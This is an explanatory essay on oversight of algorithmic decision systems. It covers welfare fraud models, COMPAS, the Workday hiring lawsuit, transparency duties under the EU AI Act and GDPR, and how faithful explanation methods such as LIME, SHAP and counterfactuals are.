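ProPublica also published its data, which allowed others to check its work. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein reported that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in the sample, because they had excluded people with less than two years of follow-up only if those people had not been rearrested. Correcting this lowered the overall rearrest rate from 45% to 36% and would lower the percentages in the third row too. The first two rows hardly changed, because each covers only people who were rearrested or only people who were not.

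The data could not show why the scores differed. ProPublica estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than White defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal records and later offending. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argued that ProPublica's statistical model had misjudged how COMPAS uses age, and that this error might explain the apparent effect of race. Northpointe could have settled the matter by publishing the formula. Outcomes were enough to measure the unequal errors, but not to identify which part of the program to change.

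The investigation affected the debate about COMPAS more than it affected the tool. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) noted that the Wisconsin court cited the investigation in its Loomis opinion. The investigation also helped lead to the warning about minority offenders. But Northpointe kept its formula and its view of fairness, and courts continued to use the tool.

### Two Dutch fraud systems

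A Dutch case raised the question of what a court should do when a government won't reveal how its system works. The system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), combined records from different agencies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including debts, housing, education and benefits. Agencies used it mainly in poor neighborhoods and did not automatically tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them.

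Civil rights organizations and a trade union, among others, sued the state because they suspected that SyRI used complex machine learning to profile people. The state said the system merely compared existing records, but refused to disclose the model or its risk indicators, arguing that people might then change their behavior to avoid detection. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague said it couldn't tell who was right. It also couldn't check whether the state had done enough to prevent discrimination against poor people or migrants.

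The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, but found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it did not make the system transparent and verifiable enough. They declared the law invalid without finding that the system had wrongly flagged any household.

The Wisconsin and Dutch courts had similar gaps in their knowledge, but the Wisconsin court treated this as a reason for caution and the Dutch court as a reason to stop. One difference is that the Dutch court was reviewing the law behind a whole program, while the Wisconsin court was reviewing one man's sentence, which the trial judge could also justify on other grounds.

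A court can ban a system without being able to monitor what agencies do afterward. The Dutch government did not appeal the SyRI ruling, but in 2022 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported that authorities had continued to use a slightly altered version of the system in some poor neighborhoods.

Lighthouse Reports learned far more about a system in Rotterdam because it obtained the model file and training data, through freedom of information requests and further reporting. The city had used machine learning since 2017 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The journalists published their results with WIRED in March 2023, in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* and related articles.

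The model was much like the fictional city's fraud score. It had 500 decision trees and used 315 facts about each person. The city had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations whose records did not separate deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. Some of the facts were caseworkers' subjective impressions, such as comments on a person's appearance. The model could not read comments. Sometimes it registered only whether a caseworker had written one, so a compliment could have the same effect on the score as a criticism.

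With the model file, the journalists could change one fact at a time, as Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. They found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. A list of flagged people would have shown this less clearly, because many of those facts go together. A single mother with limited Dutch may also have debts and a short work history, and outcomes alone would not show which of these had counted against her.

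Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. By then, outside reviewers, including the city's own court of audit, had criticized it. More than a year after the suspension, the journalists published an account of how the model had worked.

### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its system, Smart Check, was supposed to identify which new welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted it to flag fewer innocent people than caseworkers did and to treat groups more equally. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported on it in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city let the reporters examine the model and its test results.

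Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant and left out gender and nationality. It was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each fact or pair of facts, so a person can see how much each one raised or lowered the score. The city consulted academics, paid the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system, and asked a council of welfare recipients and their advocates for advice.

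Tests before the launch showed that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers corrected this by changing how much weight each past case had in training. The difference almost disappeared in their data, and in 2023 the city tried the system on about 1,600 real applications.

Smart Check was biased again during the pilot, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It would also have led to more investigations than the caseworkers' judgment, without being clearly better at finding the applications that deserved one. The city abandoned it in November 2023, after spending roughly half a million euros.

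Amsterdam's model was interpretable but still produced biased results, because reweighting old cases can balance the errors in those cases without balancing them in new ones. No one could have detected the later bias from the list of 15 contributions. The city found it by comparing the system's decisions with what happened to real applicants.

But the openness probably did help the city stop Smart Check. Officials had announced in advance what they wanted it to achieve, so they could judge that it had failed. It is harder to tell whether the council of welfare recipients had any influence. Its members understood the value choice and opposed the whole project. They didn't think the city should treat applicants as suspects, but they lacked the power to change that choice, and the city went ahead with the pilot.

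### Two cases that are still open

In May 2020, South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant, worth 370 rand (about 23 dollars) a month, for people with no income and no other grant. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were in the target group, but by 2022 only 5.6 million were receiving the grant. According to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, regulations from April 2022 limited applications to an online form and in many cases treated the automated decision as final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income.

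Two organizations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the process in court. The system could take any bank deposit as evidence of income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else. The databases were also full of errors and out of date, so they probably listed unemployed people as employed. Applicants could appeal only online, which was of little use to anyone who had already had trouble with the online form.

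In January 2025, the High Court ruled for the two organizations and declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorized the automated checks. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case when Gaffley wrote.

The court could reach its decision without a model file because treating deposits as income is a simple rule, and people can see what is wrong with it once they know about it. The number of recipients was only a warning sign. The gap between 18.3 million and 5.6 million might mean that the system was rejecting people who qualified, or that many had never applied.

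In the United States, job applicants are struggling even to prove that software assessed them. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. HR Dive reports that he inferred the rejections were automated because they often came immediately or in the middle of the night. According to court documents described in *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech* (Duffy, 2025), he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50.

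This timing suggests that a computer sent the rejection, but it is weak evidence of discrimination. An employer that automatically rejects everyone without a required license would also send rejections at night.

Mobley's lawyers have tried to get better evidence, with limited success. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, summarize a May 2026 ruling on what Workday must hand over. Workday has said publicly that it tests its products for bias, but the judge let it keep the test data secret because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to make Workday supply data about its customers' applicants, because it had no right to obtain that data from the customers on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to produce demographic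 reports about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

On June 22, 2026, another judge in the case, Rita Lin, allowed most of the disputed claims to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday may be directly liable under California law because it allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software uses medical leave and similar facts as proxies for disability. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. At this stage, a judge asks whether the allegations, if true, would be unlawful, so the ruling is not a finding that the software discriminates.

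Workday denies the claims. It told CNA that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it does not make hiring decisions (*Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*). Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, objects that human reviewers see the recommendation but not the reasoning behind it. One of the tools rates an applicant's match with a job as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low," according to a 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A recruiter with hundreds of applications may never open those marked "low," even though she has the authority to.

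On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to reject a class action that could include millions of applicants. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), it also asked her to break up an existing group of more than 15,000 people who claim age discrimination. The company says nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of their applications. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the filings on a small news site, adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Lin is due to hear the arguments on March 9, 2027.

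Workday has one serious piece of evidence. It says the plaintiffs described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from almost 500 that had not. If applicants over 40 do equally badly either way, the software may not be the cause. But the plaintiffs joined the lawsuit because they hadn't been hired, so their experiences can't show how often each kind of employer rejects older applicants. A proper comparison would need the ages and results of all applicants, including those who were hired. The applicants can't simply look these up, and apparently Workday can't either.

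### Which faults needed inside access

Outcome data alone revealed unequal errors in Broward County, and in Amsterdam they revealed a bias that the developers had missed while working with the model. But COMPAS was unusually easy to test this way because jails and courts record new arrests whatever a person's score. A fraud office usually learns the truth only about the people it investigates, so outsiders can count its false alarms but not the frauds it misses. Mobley's lawyers don't yet have the outcome data they would need.

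Outsiders needed inside access to learn which facts raised scores in Rotterdam and that Houston's school district had never checked its scores. They didn't always need access to the model itself. Lawyers learned about Houston's practice by questioning the district, and the South African case depended mainly on the rules the system applied and the quality of its records.

Outsiders who had only the results did not get a bad value choice replaced by a better one in any of these cases. ProPublica came closest, but Northpointe defended its idea of fairness and kept it. The developer of the hospital algorithm did work on a new target, after researchers who knew that the old target was cost had compared the scores with patients' health. The value reading predicts this pattern, but the cases support it only weakly, because agencies in the other cases mostly dropped the system or kept using it, and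 seldom replaced a value choice, whatever outsiders knew.

The cases give less support to the claim that all oversight requires transparency. The Houston teachers and the opponents of SyRI won without learning how the scores were calculated, because judges treated the secrecy itself as the problem. This kind of oversight works best for systems that an agency can do without, because a judge who has established only that a system is unverifiable can forbid its use but can't say how to improve it.

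The record is also biased, since a case reaches a court or a newspaper only if somebody suspects a problem and has the time and money to pursue it. Mobley suspected software partly because of the hour at which the rejections arrived, and he would have had less reason to sue if the employers had held their emails until the next morning. The record therefore omits cases in which opacity hid a fault completely, which makes outside scrutiny look more effective than it is. It probably also omits cases in which a city published its plans, received a sensible objection and quietly changed the design, which makes openness look less useful than it is.

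## What must be disclosed under European law, to whom, and from when?

Derek Mobley had to infer from the time of day his rejections arrived that software had assessed him. Disclosure duties are meant to make such guesswork unnecessary by requiring someone to provide information before anyone suspects a problem.

Two European laws impose such duties on systems like the fraud score. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly requires the software company to inform the city, though it also gives households some rights against the city. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights against whoever decides how to use their personal data. Both laws have an Article 13 on transparency, but the AI Act's covers what providers must tell deployers, while the GDPR's covers what organizations must tell the people whose data they collect.

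### Does the AI Act cover the fraud score?

The duties described here apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including deciding who may receive essential public benefits, or whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A score that selects households for fraud investigation probably falls under this use, although the city could argue that an investigation is not yet a decision about benefits.

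The city couldn't avoid the duties by pointing out that a caseworker makes the final decision. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification under these guidelines because it doesn't change what the system is for. The draft also treats connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so the company couldn't avoid the duties by selling the score and the flagging tool as separate products. The Commission could still revise the draft when Arthur Cox summarized it.

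The Act's definition of an AI system leaves a larger gap. It covers software that "infers" from its input how to generate an output, and the Act's introductory recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. The fraud model is covered because it learned its formula from old files. The Australian welfare software, which spread people's income evenly over the year, made an error at least as harmful, but a European copy of it probably would not be covered. The GDPR applies to both if they process personal data.

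### What the company must tell the city

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to understand its output and use it properly. The type and degree of transparency must be enough for the provider and the deployer to meet their other obligations, but the Act doesn't specify an amount of information.

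This wording doesn't require an interpretable model. The city has to interpret the output, which means knowing what 0.83 stands for and how far to trust it, and it might manage that without following 500 decision trees. *Recital 72* of the AI Act sounds more demanding because it says deployers should be able to understand how the system works, but recitals only help to interpret a law and can't add duties to its articles.

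The company must also supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to the deployer. The table lists the minimum contents Article 13(3) requires, with an example of what each item could mean for the fraud score.

| Clause | What the instructions must contain | Example for the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The provider's identity and contact details | Whom the city calls when scores look wrong |
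| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Selecting housing-benefit files for review |
| (b)(ii) | Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | The training files cover only households that someone already suspected |
| (b)(iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances of use or misuse that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | A city might stop payments because of the score alone |
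| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | A list of the facts that raised a score most |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for particular people or groups | False alarms among single parents |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training and test data | The sixty facts and their formats |
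| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret and use the output | Whether 0.83 is a reliable probability |
| (c) | Changes that the provider planned in advance | Retraining every January |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | A warning when a household is unlike the training cases |
| (e) | Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | How often to recheck accuracy |
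| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Records of each score and each override |

Clause (b)(ii) could do the most good. A company that explained where its 8,000 training files came from would have given the city a reason to distrust the scores before the city investigated anyone. But the clause covers only known or foreseeable circumstances. A company that tested the model on more files of the same kind might have reported excellent accuracy and, in good faith, seen nothing to warn about.

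Four of the seven items under (b), including those on explaining outputs, performance for particular groups and training data, apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". The provider is the first to decide whether they apply. A provider whose software can't produce explanations may conclude that it has no explanatory capability to describe.

The Act also counts a public authority as a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A city that does this is both provider and deployer, so Article 13 requires it to write instructions for itself. These may still help its fraud office, but no one outside the city receives them.

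### The value choices that the instructions can leave out

Even if the company follows every clause, it might state in the instructions that the model is for selecting files that may contain fraud without disclosing that it learned to predict an investigator's finding rather than fraud itself. The company could include this as relevant information about its training data, but a less forthcoming company could treat the stated purpose as enough. The hospital algorithm shows why the omission would matter, since a program to help sick patients relied on predicted costs.

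No clause expressly requires an explanation of how investigators separated fraud from honest mistakes in the 8,000 files, either. The input specifications would probably show that the model uses changes of address, but they needn't include how much a move adds to a score or why the company thought it fair to count moves.

Figures for each group might show that an honest household in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The city would then know that the company had not made the false-positive rates equal. But it might not learn which other kind of equality the company preferred, or that another equally accurate model would have scored the woman below the threshold.

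The threshold is a special case because the city chose it. The company might recommend a range in its instructions or report error rates at several cutoffs. But it can't disclose why the city picked 0.80, and Article 13 doesn't require the city to tell its caseworkers or residents how that threshold balances false alarms against missed frauds.

The company does have to record many of these choices in its technical documentation. Article 11 and Annex IV require this documentation to cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimize, and how much its different parameters matter. This comes close to what the value reading requires. Authorities can request the documentation, but the Act doesn't require the company to give it to the city.

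### What the caseworker must be able to do

Article 13 gives information to the deployer as an organization. The Act turns to the individual overseer in Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people assigned to oversight, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to

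- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and notice when it isn't working normally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

So besides a score labelled "high risk", the caseworker would need to know, for example, that the scores are less reliable for households with changing wages, and she would need a button to dismiss the flag. The provider can build such measures into the software or specify them for the deployer to carry out, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe them.

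Article 26 then requires the city to use the system according to those instructions. The city must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A caseworker who can confirm a flag alone but needs her manager's permission to dismiss one arguably lacks the required authority. If she has two minutes per file, she arguably lacks the required support, and the company can't fix either problem with better instructions.

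The Act requires the provider only to enable the caseworker to be aware of automation bias, not to ensure that she resists it. A training slide with the sentence "people tend to trust computers too much" might satisfy the wording. Experiments are needed to establish whether overseers then catch more mistakes.

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticize this approach in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They argue that the Act puts the awareness duty on providers, although both a system's design and the context of its use can cause automation bias. They also question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the bias directly, and they expect the duty to be hard to enforce. If the caseworker confirms a wrong flag, an authority would have to work out whether she trusted the score too much, misread the file or had been told to hurry.

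Defenders of the split can answer that each party gets the duties it can perform, since only the company can change the screen and only the city can change the caseworker's workload. That works if the duties leave no gap between them, but each side can also blame the other, with the company citing its warning and the city citing the caseworker's training certificate.

The training duty that covers all AI systems has also become weaker. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed Article 4 of the Act so that providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent is more important for the caseworker.

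### What the woman can find out

Article 13 of the AI Act doesn't entitle the woman with the score of 0.83 to anything. The first provision that helps her is Article 26(11), which requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when they use such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The city would have to inform all 50,000 households, since it scores all of them. A sentence on the benefit form might be enough, but it wouldn't tell the woman that her score was high.

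Article 86 goes further by letting a person obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The woman would have a strong claim if the city suspended her housing benefit because the system flagged her, but probably not if a caseworker only looked through her file and closed it.

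The GDPR may entitle her to more information about the calculation. Articles 13 and 14 require organizations to inform people when collecting their personal data, whether directly or from another source. Article 15 lets people request the data an organization holds about them, which she could use to discover that the city had recorded somebody else's address as hers. All three articles also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22, and to information about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions.

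Article 22 restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest solely on automated processing. An organization may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

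The EU Court of Justice has made it harder for the city to argue that the rule doesn't cover its decisions. The city's argument would be that they are not "solely" automated, because a caseworker confirms every flag.

### Two rulings on credit scores

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

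The Court rejected this division in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

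The fraud score isn't about a contract, and a court would also have to decide whether an investigation affects the woman significantly enough. But the same reasoning could apply if a caseworker signs all 600 flags unread, because the score would then determine the result in practice. If the caseworker reads the files and dismisses 250 of them, the city can more plausibly say that a person decides. Better oversight by the caseworker could therefore weaken the woman's right to information about the score's logic. Article 86 of the AI Act would partly make up for this because it also covers decisions in which a person used the system's output.

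The Court explained the term "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked for an explanation, which Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving by invoking its trade secrets.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

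The city could follow this suggestion by telling the woman that her score would have been 0.55 instead of 0.83 if she hadn't moved. She could then explain that a landlord had evicted her twice, or prove that one of the moves never happened. But the letter would help her only if it described the model correctly, and some explanation methods don't guarantee that.

Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secret protection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests of both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. In Wisconsin, Northpointe could keep its weights from both Loomis and the judges. Under the Court's approach, a company could still keep its weights from the person it scored, but the authority or court would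 be able to check whether it had a good reason.

These rights have limits that matter for fraud detection. Article 23 of the GDPR lets national laws restrict them to protect important public interests, including social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Article 86 of the AI Act also allows exceptions in other laws. A country could therefore refuse to tell people which facts raise their scores, on the grounds that this would help fraudsters, but its law would have to pass the kind of review that SyRI failed.

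Companies also have a financial reason to comply with the GDPR. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros in August 2026. The fine shows how large a penalty a regulator is willing to impose, but it is under appeal and the courts may not uphold it.

### When the duties begin

The GDPR's rights already apply, but the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not. For the uses listed in Annex III, those duties were supposed to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards weren't ready and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

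The Omnibus postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26. Its effect on Article 86 is less clear, because that article is outside the postponed part of the Act but applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed. The woman would probably struggle to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

Older systems get more time. If the company lawfully sells the fraud model to one city before the start date, it can keep selling that model to other cities without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Act as adopted in 2024 also required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hadn't changed. Still, companies have an incentive to launch before December 2027 and then change as little as possible, even if the model needs improvement.

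Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, under strict safeguards. This may help cities find problems sooner, because they no longer have to depend on the company to check whether a score wrongly flags one ethnic group more often.

### The unfinished standards

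Companies will look to technical standards to learn what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews each one and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that complies with such a standard is presumed to comply with the law, and a public authority that disagrees has to prove that the system does not comply.

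EN 18286, the first standard written to support the Act, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a guide to the quality management that Article 17 requires of providers. The standard covers matters such as governance and documentation but leaves transparency to another standard.

The plan for that other standard has changed several times. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalog of Serbia's standards institute, still listed transparency and human oversight together in one draft, prEN 18229-3. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed transparency separately as prEN 18229-2 and kept prEN 18229-3 for human oversight. A third draft, prEN 18229-1, covers only logging. It went out for comment in May, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

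The human oversight draft followed in August, and the German standards body DIN accepted comments on it until October 7. According to the table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft divides oversight into reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It also has clauses on the conditions for leaving oversight measures to deployers, on awareness of automation bias and on testing for that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that standards draw on research into automation bias. A serious test would go beyond the awareness that Article 14 mentions. For example, a provider might show caseworkers some deliberately wrong scores and count how many they accept.

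The transparency standard is further behind. DIN lists January 2027 for publication of the draft, and VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), published by the German engineering association in November, still describes the standard as a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two bodies had adopted special measures to have the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. DIN's schedule would leave less than a year for comments, revisions, approval and the Commission's review before Article 13 takes effect for the fraud score.

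According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025), a civil society organization complained that the bodies drafting the EU's AI standards don't have to make certain information public. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures that the adoption of these standards is transparent, inclusive and accountable. This matters because the drafters may in effect decide whether a provider has to disclose what its model was trained to predict.

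### Is the standard of sufficiency too vague?

The main legal criticism of Article 13 is that a provider can't tell how much transparency is sufficient, and neither can a city that suspects it received too little. Luca Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (2024) examines the tensions behind this problem. Providers, deployers, oversight bodies and affected people want explanations for different purposes, and a provider may have commercial reasons to disclose less than the others need.

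The provider also usually assesses its own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body. The software company would therefore check its own fraud score, decide that the instructions are clear and complete, and declare that the system meets the Act's requirements. An authority can disagree later, but cities may have been using the score for years by then.

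There are good reasons for flexible wording. A radiologist with a few seconds per image needs different information from a caseworker who can spend an hour on a file, and a rule requiring the same report for both would serve at least one of them badly. A detailed list of explanation methods would also become outdated quickly. VDE, which sells advice on complying with Article 13, calls it one of the world's most rigorous transparency frameworks for AI. The article does require specific information, such as tested accuracy and foreseeable risks.

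Courts can also clarify vague terms. The GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved" was hardly clearer than the AI Act's "sufficiently transparent" until the Court explained it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But that ruling came almost seven years after the GDPR began to apply, and only because a customer had her own right to the information and persisted. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the information is owed to the city, which may not want to sue for more of it, because detailed instructions would add to its obligations under Article 26 and to its responsibility if it ignored a warning.

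Flexibility is much easier to justify for the form and detail of an explanation than for the few basic facts that every deployer needs, whatever the use. The transparency standard could let providers choose how to explain a score but require all of them to state which recorded outcome the model predicts, who recorded it, and how the error rates change with the threshold.

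## Do the explanations that systems give describe what they do?

Suppose the European standard lets the software company choose how to explain the woman's score. The company could approximate its model with a simpler formula, divide the score among the sixty facts, or tell her what would have had to be different for her score to change. Software can produce all three automatically. But an explanation helps her contest the decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the calculation that produced 0.83.

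### Three ways to explain a score

A program called LIME builds a local approximation of the model. It makes many altered copies of the woman's file, for example with one move instead of three, and runs each copy through the 500 decision trees. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, in which the copies most similar to her real file count most. The weights serve as the explanation, and a large weight for moves means that moves affect the score a lot for households like hers. The weighted sum describes the model only for files similar to hers, and it can't fully capture the effect of facts that matter only in combination.

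SHAP, another program, uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose a smaller fraud model uses only two facts about a household, three recent moves (A) and changing wages (B). It scores the household 0.2 with neither fact, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.8 with both. How much A adds depends on whether B is already included, so SHAP calculates the amount for both orders and takes the average.

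| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B first, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two contributions add up to 0.6, the difference between this household's score and the score with neither fact. But the woman can't use them to work out how far her score would fall if she disproved one of the facts. Without the moves, it would fall from 0.8 to 0.3, a drop of 0.5 rather than 0.4. Moves and changing wages together add 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley method splits this extra amount evenly between them.

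Sixty facts can be combined in more than a quintillion ways, so programs estimate the values from a sample of combinations or use shortcuts that suit the type of model. The model needs an input for every fact, so to leave one out, programs usually substitute that fact's values from other households. The result then depends on which households the company picks. If most of them had also moved three times, the woman's moves would seem to contribute almost nothing.

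A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "your household would not have been flagged if you had moved only once." The EU Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The company can check it by running the changed file through the model, so it can be exactly true even if nobody can follow how the model works. However, there are often several true counterfactuals. If the two-fact model flags every household that scores above 0.6, removing either the moves or the changing wages would remove the flag. The company can choose which one to put in its letter.

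With a threshold of 0.25, either fact would trigger the flag on its own. If the woman proved that she never moved, she would still face an investigation because of her wages. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines how language models explain denied requests, finds that naming any single reason fails the applicant when a denial has several. A useful letter would have to list everything the woman needs to change or correct.

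None of these methods reveals why the city defined fraud as it did or why it chose that threshold. The contributions of 0.4 and 0.2 are the same whether the threshold is 0.25 or 0.6. They would also look just as convincing if the model had learned from careless investigators.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-one said they had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted toward the denial according to one method and against it according to another.

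The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. For a neural network trained on seven facts about COMPAS defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed more on which five facts mattered most, but any two lists of five facts out of seven must share at least three. They disagreed more on data about loan applicants, with twenty facts per person, and on a model that classified news articles by their words. Explanations of a score based on sixty facts would probably disagree too.

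Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite explanation method, or didn't know how to decide.

The methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the two-fact model, the Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.2. A local approximation that used only the household's own file and the two files that each differ from it in one fact would give weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. The approximation is faithful only close to the file it explains, however. For a household with neither fact, it would predict a score of 0, while the model gives 0.2.

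A letter that calls the moves "the main reason" is therefore incomplete unless it states how the company measured their importance. Otherwise the company can try several methods and send the result it likes best. Earlier research cited by Krishna and colleagues showed that companies can even make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent.

### Using a model that needs no separate explanation

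The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that offices should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She says that separate explanations "must be wrong" for some people, because if an explanation always matched the black box, the office could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person who receives one can't tell whether hers is wrong.

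Even an explanation that predicts every output correctly may use different facts from the model. A model for predicting reoffending might use age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in American data. A second model, built to explain the first, could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, although the first never used race. A defendant who read that rule would wrongly believe that the system had used his race, and would contest that instead of its use of his age and criminal record.

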